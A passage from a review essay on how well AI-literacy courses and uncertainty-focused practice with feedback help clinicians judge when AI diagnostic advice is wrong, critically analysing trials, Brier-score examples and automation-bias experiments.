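| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

(The confidence intervals are from the preprint.)

The average understates the effect on the three cases where ChatGPT's advice contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its loss on the flawed cases would be about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it would be about 40 points per flawed case.

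The trial shows that errors in an LLM's advice strongly affect physicians who have taken a substantial course. It cannot show what the course did, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course was valuable, but if they would have lost 14 or fewer, it was useless or even harmful. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that AI literacy training "did not eliminate automation bias". A reader could easily take this to mean that the training did not work, which the trial did not test.

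Even the narrower reading is less secure than it looks, because the comparison group had correct advice instead of no advice. Suppose a physician would score 60% on each case alone and 85% with correct advice. If she recognised and ignored every planted error, she would score 85% on the three cases with correct advice and 60% on the three with errors, an average of 72.5%. This is almost exactly what the second group scored, but her lower score would come from having less help, not from automation bias. Another physician might also score 85% with correct advice, but 80% alone and about 62% with wrong advice. Her average would be nearly the same, although the errors would have made her less accurate than she was alone.

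An earlier trial by the same team makes the first possibility hard to dismiss. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians working without an LLM scored 42.6%, also with 75 minutes for up to six cases. If the cases were equally hard and the marking equally strict in both trials, physicians whose advice was wrong half the time still did far better than they would have alone. That is a large assumption, since the physicians were different and the cases may have been too.

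Some of the 44 physicians probably adopted planted errors, given how many consulted the advice and how far the scores for the leading diagnosis fell. But measuring the size of the effect, as Alberdi defines it, would require a third group with no AI. Counting the wrong diagnoses that repeated a planted error would also give more direct evidence than the difference in scores.

Qazi and colleagues later tested warnings on 72 similarly trained physicians. Those who saw the warnings reasoned better than those who did not, so the course evidently left room for improvement.

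### A lecture and a chatbot for medical students

Education could also begin before students have much clinical knowledge to check an AI against. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried this with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. After an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

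Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. The overall improvement was statistically significant, and the students who did worst at first gained the most. Some of that pattern would appear even without AI, because students with a good first ranking had little room to improve and some of the bad first rankings were due to bad luck.

Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 29% became less accurate, even though they had just heard a lecture on AI's limitations. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not seem able to reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence.

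The ratings only weakly support this conclusion. The students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and a student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot would be right to call it influential whether the change was good or bad. To find out whether she could tell good changes from bad ones, the researchers would have had to ask how likely she thought her new ranking was to be better than the old one. The harmful changes are more worrying than the ratings, although a student can also make a good ranking worse by misunderstanding sound advice.

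Every student attended the lecture and worked on the same case, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture reduced the number of harmful changes. Hayden and colleagues propose combining such teaching with practice on cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards. This is closer to practice with feedback than to an ordinary introductory course.

### Comparing trained with untrained clinicians

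Woods and colleagues found no randomised trials among the 27 studies they reviewed. One study compared 33 participants in a two-day online course with 29 people on a waiting list, but it measured knowledge and attitudes instead of diagnoses.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, came closer to measuring how training affects decisions. In each of three sessions, nine radiology residents suggested up to three diagnoses for each of ten difficult brain MRI scans. In the first session they searched the internet in the usual way. In the second they used Perplexity, an LLM-based search engine, without instruction. In the third they used it again after a tutorial of at most ten minutes. Each set of scans appeared equally often in each session, so differences in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the results.

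| | Internet search | LLM before the tutorial | LLM after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 32.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| High or very high confidence | 18% | 31% | 54% |

The gain of almost 18 points after the tutorial was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the test treated 175 answers from nine people as independent. The tutorial also always came last, after the residents had used Perplexity on ten scans, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tool or with hard neuroradiology cases.

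If the tutorial helped, it was probably by improving the AI's advice. Its script instructed residents to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its location, and to leave out irrelevant history. It included a warning that poor descriptions can produce misleading suggestions, but did not cover how often the LLM was wrong or how to recognise a wrong answer. The share of their queries that were strings of keywords fell from 65% before the tutorial to under 5% afterwards. The share that produced invented or incorrect content hardly changed (4.6% before and 5.7% after).

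Better prompts are a real benefit. The 2023 GPT-4 trial, in which physicians wrote their own prompts, had already suggested that poor prompting was one cause of under-performance. But a clinician who gets better advice still has to judge it. After the tutorial, the residents were correct more often and confident more often, but these averages do not show whether they were confident in the cases they got right.

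Al-Qaaneh's study of the 90-minute course was much larger, with 326 physicians from 39 countries, but its result is harder to interpret. Average scores on a multiple-choice test of clinical decisions rose from 56.9% before the course to 77.6% after it, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only on the second test, so someone who skipped the course and copied GPT-4's answers might have improved just as much. The participants were also a motivated minority, as only 326 of the 1,665 eligible applicants completed the course and both tests.

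The researchers considered an untrained control group impractical because the course was participants' main incentive. A waiting-list control group would have kept that incentive, and its members could have taken the second test with GPT-4 before taking the course.

A randomised trial cannot isolate the effect of training if the two groups also use different tools. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* describes a trial that randomly assigned doctors to five minutes of training in either using ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. The first group then answered questions with ChatGPT and the second with an internet search, and both could consult the same national guideline. Any difference between the groups could come from the training, from ChatGPT or from both.

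The earlier trial by Qazi's team has the opposite limitation, because both of its groups were trained. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, the 20-hour course covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The 58 physicians who finished the trial scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. This difference measures the benefit of having GPT-4o, not of taking the course, though the researchers take it as support for AI education.

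In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not include such a course, physicians gained 2 points from GPT-4. Training may explain some of the difference between the two gains, but the comparison cannot show how much. The American physicians scored 74% without the model, so they had far less to gain than physicians who began at 42.6%, and the trials also differed in their participants.

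Even after the course, the Pakistani physicians who could use GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). They must have rejected some good advice, failed to ask for it, or written prompts that produced worse advice. A course that mainly warns about errors could lead physicians to reject good advice more often.

To isolate the effect of a general course, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take it now or later, and give both groups the same AI advice, some of it wrong, before the second group takes the course. If every clinician recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, researchers could use Schemmer's two measures to tell whether the trained group had become better at telling good advice from bad, or had only become more trusting or more suspicious of all AI advice.

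## Training aimed at uncertainty and model failure

Uncertainty-focused training gives clinicians practice, with feedback, in judging how likely a particular model is to be right on a particular case. A general course might teach a radiologist that AI makes mistakes, whereas this training would let her discover, for example, that her own hospital's software tends to label old scars as tumours, and would test whether she can spot these errors.

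| | General AI literacy education | Uncertainty-focused training |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How AI works, its uses and risks, sometimes measures of accuracy | How often one model is right, and on which cases it tends to fail |
| Practice material | Lectures, discussions, sample prompts, invented cases | Past cases with the model's actual outputs |
| Feedback | Often none, or a quiz on the course content | The true diagnosis after each judgement, and a running score |
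| Link to a model and site | Usually weak | One version of one model, with local patients and equipment |
| Outcome measured | Mostly satisfaction, attitudes and knowledge | Accuracy of the stated probabilities, and decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong |

Some courses would fall between the two columns. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* proposes a general module on calibration and dataset shift, and an exercise in which students test a dermatology model on different patient groups. But a doctor can understand calibration without knowing whether the software in her own clinic is well calibrated. Pesapane would ask whether any AI course teaches radiologists to be the first to notice when a tool is failing in their own department.

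### One practice session

Suppose a hospital uses software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. For a training session, the hospital picks ten past patients whose true diagnosis is known. The trainee looks at each X-ray with the software's output and confidence score. She writes down her own diagnosis and her estimate of the chance that the software is right, and then learns the true diagnosis.

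Suppose the software is right on six of the ten. An instructor can use the Brier score to grade the trainee's stated chances, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If she always says 90%, each right output adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. If she always says 60%, her score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24, and lower scores are better.

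A trainee who rates every output 60% likely to be correct has learned how often the software is right, but not which outputs to doubt. The table compares her with three other trainees.

| Chance she states | Average | Brier score | Wrong outputs she puts below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 90% | 0.33 | 0 of 4 |
| 60% every time | 60% | 0.24 | 0 of 4 |
| 80% for six outputs (five right), 30% for four (one right) | 60% | 0.16 | 3 of 4 |
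| 80% for six outputs (three right), 30% for four (three right) | 60% | 0.36 | 1 of 4 |

Three of these trainees have an average rating of exactly 60%, but only the one with a Brier score of 0.16 can use her doubts to find errors. Three of the four outputs she rated at 30% are wrong, so rechecking those four would mostly mean rechecking errors. The trainee with a score of 0.36 would mostly recheck outputs that were right. A training programme therefore has to report how well trainees separate right outputs from wrong ones, as well as their average rating.

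The same problem arises in experiments on AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of decisions with the simplest display to 66.9% with the most detailed one, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. The detailed displays made people follow the AI more often but did not help them distinguish right advice from wrong.

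Ten cases are also far too few to learn from. Software that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer right in about one of every eight sets of ten, so a trainee could easily misjudge its accuracy. Even with 100 cases, an observed accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. To find out whether the trainee has learned something general, the hospital would have to test her on new cases without feedback.

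### Practice with feedback

Learning the right answer after each case seems essential. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with an LLM assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each question, they adjusted to how reliable the assistant was. Without that feedback, a helpful assistant and an unhelpful one influenced them equally by the end.

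The paper also cites earlier research in which people seemed able to judge advisers without feedback, apparently by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. This method works only when their own answers are right. A doctor who judged software this way would be misled when her own diagnosis was wrong, which is when she most needs the software's help.

A small study suggests that asking physicians to think about the AI's reliability is not enough. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say for each case whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list, but the researchers did not tell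 them whether they were right.

These ten diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly judged whether the list contained the right diagnosis 61.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They thought the right diagnosis was there for 87% of the lists that contained it, but also for 64% of the lists that did not.

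When the physicians judged the list correctly, they also diagnosed the patient correctly more often (54.5% against 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging the AI well improves diagnosis, because a physician who already knows what the patient has can easily see whether it is on the list.

The best evidence that people can learn to judge an AI's confidence comes from a study of the general public. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score was useful. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score for 50 rounds, and typically finished in about nine minutes.

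| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. To explain how, the researchers fitted a formula to the judgements:

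log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log odds the AI states

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight she gives its score. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so an answer with 60% confidence seemed about 71% likely to be right. In the group whose scores were too high, such an answer was almost always wrong. In the researchers' account of learning, each surprise changes b and w, and bigger surprises change them more. By the end, people's beliefs were close to the truth for the first three kinds of score.

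Participants found reversed scores much harder to use. In the group that received them, 44% never became reliably better than chance, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. They had learned to ignore the score but not to interpret it in reverse.

Clinicians probably won't learn as fast from real software. An ideal judge using the scores in this experiment could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. The medical language model that Senoglu and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.69. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an ideal judge using that model's scores would be correct only about 64% of the time. Clinicians can make up some of the difference because, unlike the participants, they also have a patient or an image to examine.

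### Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses

A clinician deciding whether to overrule a model also has to know how likely she is to be right. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* tested whether feedback improves this skill. The researchers randomly assigned 125 interns at Dutch university medical centres to three groups, and each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and the third also learned why. All then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback.

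The researchers used R-squared, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), to measure how closely confidence tracked accuracy. It was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations. R-squared was higher with feedback, but confidence was still a weak guide to accuracy in every group. R-squared also does not measure overconfidence that is the same on every case.

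The interns who received feedback also became better at diagnosis, so the researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own answers or whether their confidence was justified more often because more of their answers were correct. Either would benefit patients, but only better self-assessment would help an intern recognise when she should defer to a model.

In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists looked at 30 images, half of them with a torn anterior cruciate ligament, and estimated the probability that the ligament was torn. Among 60 radiologists, those with more experience were better calibrated. Twelve trainees took the test at the start and end of a rotation of two to four weeks, during which they reviewed the signs of a tear, and their calibration improved (p = 0.028). There was no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the review,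 the rest of the rotation or taking the test twice.

Neither study involved AI, so neither answers the question that Caplin and colleagues left open, whether people use AI better once their calibration improves.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several points where feedback can fail. People may not change their opinion of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. A training session should therefore record both the trainee's stated probability and her final diagnosis. If her probabilities improve but her diagnoses do not, more feedback of the same kind is unlikely to help.

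### Seeing the automation fail

Experiments in process control suggest that people learn more from seeing automation fail than from a warning that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves. During practice, the aid also missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

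In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%, because the first group had learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from training.

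The spacecraft's faults eventually became obvious, so students who missed one soon found out. Radiologists don't reliably get such prompt feedback about missed cancers, so training is more valuable to them.

The benefit was narrow, however. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced misses did no better than the others. They had learned to watch the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by the same group in which students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

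For diagnostic AI, this means that showing radiologists false alarms will probably not protect them against cancers the AI misses. Training has to include every kind of failure that matters, here both wrong marks and missing ones.

Practice with wrong diagnoses can reduce commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

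| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The researchers told all the students to always check the aid's diagnoses. Overall, 20% of those who had only this warning followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had also seen the aid fail earlier.

These results seem to conflict with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review is right if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the students who had seen a failure still made the error. But a fall from 20% to 5% would be valuable in a hospital.

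This kind of training may be unable to prevent some errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those seem to have looked at it without taking it in.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to medicine, because clinicians often lack readings that could show whether the aid is right. The students had such readings, as did the participants in Skitka's experiments.

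### Learning where a model goes wrong

Another approach is to teach people which kinds of cases a model handles badly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* with 150 online workers, who could either answer each question about a Wikipedia passage themselves or hand it to an AI. The researchers had built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

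Fifty of the workers first went through nine teaching examples. An algorithm chose the examples expected to improve decisions most if people applied each lesson to similar questions. For each example, workers answered the question or handed it to the AI, then learned the right answer and the AI's answer. Next, they saw two related questions that marked the limits of the lesson, one where they should trust the AI and one where they should not. Finally, they wrote down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at soccer", which they could consult during the test.

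The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer. The taught group averaged 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6, so the teaching had no detectable benefit overall. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, though, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers scored higher than untaught workers on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and lower on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

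Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate rules. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Understanding the teaching may not explain the difference, because those 25 workers may have been more careful or more able to begin with. The teaching method also affected how many people understood. In a third group, which saw highlighted words in place of the related questions, only 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules.

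A real diagnostic model's failures would be harder to learn. This AI failed on whole topics with simple names, and half the workers still missed the pattern. A medical model might do worse on small tumours in dense breasts imaged on one brand of scanner, and get only some of those wrong. But radiologists know far more about mammograms than the workers knew about the questions, and they have more reason to pay attention.

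The closest clinical test involved lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave each of 20 Dutch radiologists one of two introductions to an AI that finds nodules on CT scans. Both used three scans to illustrate an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. One version only presented this information, while the other also asked four questions about what the AI could and could not do and gave feedback on the answers.

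Both groups understood the AI better afterwards. Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. Across 140 assessments, they changed their nodule count 27 times, their estimate of the chance of cancer 32 times and their follow-up advice 12 times. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they made changes, but with so few radiologists, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The number of changes also does not show whether they were improvements. All the scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the study could not test whether either introduction prevented false alarms in healthy people.

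The AI in this study shows why training should cover a specific product. It labelled each nodule benign or malignant and marked its confidence as low, medium or high. When it labelled a nodule malignant with high confidence, the chance that the nodule was malignant was 38%. Few radiologists would guess that figure from the label, and a general course could not teach it.

### Whether the effects last

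There is little evidence that these skills last. The Dutch interns took their test immediately after practising. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure seemed to protect students well after 5 correct diagnoses (0 errors against 6) but hardly at all after 20 (2 against 3). This pattern is consistent with a fading effect, but the counts are tiny, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses.

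In another process-control experiment, 45 people practised for three and a half hours and took a three-hour test a week later. Practice left some with more trust in the automation than others, but these differences disappeared during the test. People who had practised with an aid that missed faults were especially likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which also suggests that experience of one kind of failure does not prepare people for a different kind.

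Regular practice might keep the effects of training from fading, and hospitals would need it anyway because models change. An update can make old lessons misleading by altering which cases a model gets wrong or what its scores mean. The experiment with coloured dots suggests that people can adapt within 50 cases if a model only becomes more or less confident. But many would struggle if features that used to signal a reliable output came to signal an unreliable one, as with the reversed scores.

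New cases could come from daily work. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line every time they overrule the model or it overrules them. After a year, he argues, the record will show where the tool fails in their department, which no published study can do. The record would omit every case in which the radiologist and the model made the same mistake, including cancers that both missed. To find those, a hospital has to connect its readings with later scans, biopsies and diagnoses. *Improving the Relationship Between Confidence and Competence* (2022), a review of research relevant to radiology training, recommends giving radiologists easier access to such outcomes to narrow the gap between how well they think they perform and how well they do.

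### Rare errors and general distrust

If software is wrong in 5% of cases, a trainee would have to review about 400 ordinary cases to see 20 errors. A training set therefore has to contain a higher proportion of errors than ordinary work does, as the ten-case session did. But a trainee who sees the software fail on four cases in ten may come to expect the same error rate at work.

The trainee who did best in that session doubted three of the four wrong outputs and one of the six right ones. She might be equally good at telling them apart in daily work, where the software is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. She would then doubt about 38 of the 50 wrong outputs and about 158 of the 950 right ones, so about four out of five of her doubts would be mistaken.

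If a clinician overruled the software every time she doubted it, she would reject far more good advice than bad. If she took a second look instead, she would re-examine about 196 cases in 1,000, and those would include three quarters of all errors. Her doubts are therefore useful only as a reason to look again. Because errors are more common in the training session than in daily use, trainers should tell her the software's usual error rate and let her finish with a set of cases that has a realistic share of errors. By the odds correction for a changed base rate, an output that she correctly judges 80% likely to be right in the session is about 98% likely to be right in daily use, provided that the errors in the session resemble ordinary ones.

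Critics of failure exposure worry that it will make people distrust the software. In the simulation by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust dropped sharply after a failure, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of students who had seen no failures. Their behaviour changed much less. They checked 97% of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, distrust of the aid's alarms did not extend to its diagnoses. The online workers who had learned where the AI failed handed it slightly more questions than the untaught group did (55% against 49%).

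None of these participants were clinicians. Students in a simulation can check a diagnosis with a few clicks, but a doctor who has become suspicious of the AI may have to order a scan, so a trial of such training should also measure under-reliance.

### No direct comparison with general courses

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to uncertainty-focused training or a general AI course and then compared their diagnoses. Ewals and colleagues tested two introductions to a single product. In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, all the physicians had taken a general course, and none received practice with feedback instead.

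*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied the effect of teaching people about machine learning, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites it as evidence that AI literacy is one of the factors that affect reliance. This is a reason to take general courses seriously, but it does not show which kind of training a hospital should buy.

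In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and medical trainees to decide whether children needed an autism evaluation. Each participant read four real case histories, two with an AI's suggestion and two without. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had completed their training were right 67% of the time, and those who had not were never right. This difference could be mistaken for evidence that training protects clinicians.

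"Training" here means medical training, and none of the participants had formal education in AI. The percentages also come from very few decisions (four of six for the fully trained group and none of four for the others). In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. When the AI was right, the fully trained group did slightly worse than the trainees (9 of 16 decisions against 11 of 16). This may be chance, or they may have given good advice too little weight. The researchers recommend AI literacy training, but their experiment did not test it.

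*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* encourages using confidence measurements to protect young pathologists from over-reliance, but concludes that a dedicated, long-term study would be needed to find out how confidence scores affect their training.

The waiting-list trial proposed earlier for general courses could settle the question if researchers added a third group that received uncertainty-focused training. Both kinds of training would have to take the same number of hours, since people may improve just by spending longer with the software, and the researchers would need to retest everyone some months later. The general course is much cheaper because every hospital can use the same recording. For uncertainty-focused training, each hospital would have to collect its own cases and replace them when the model changes, so this training would have to improve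 diagnoses enough to justify the extra work.
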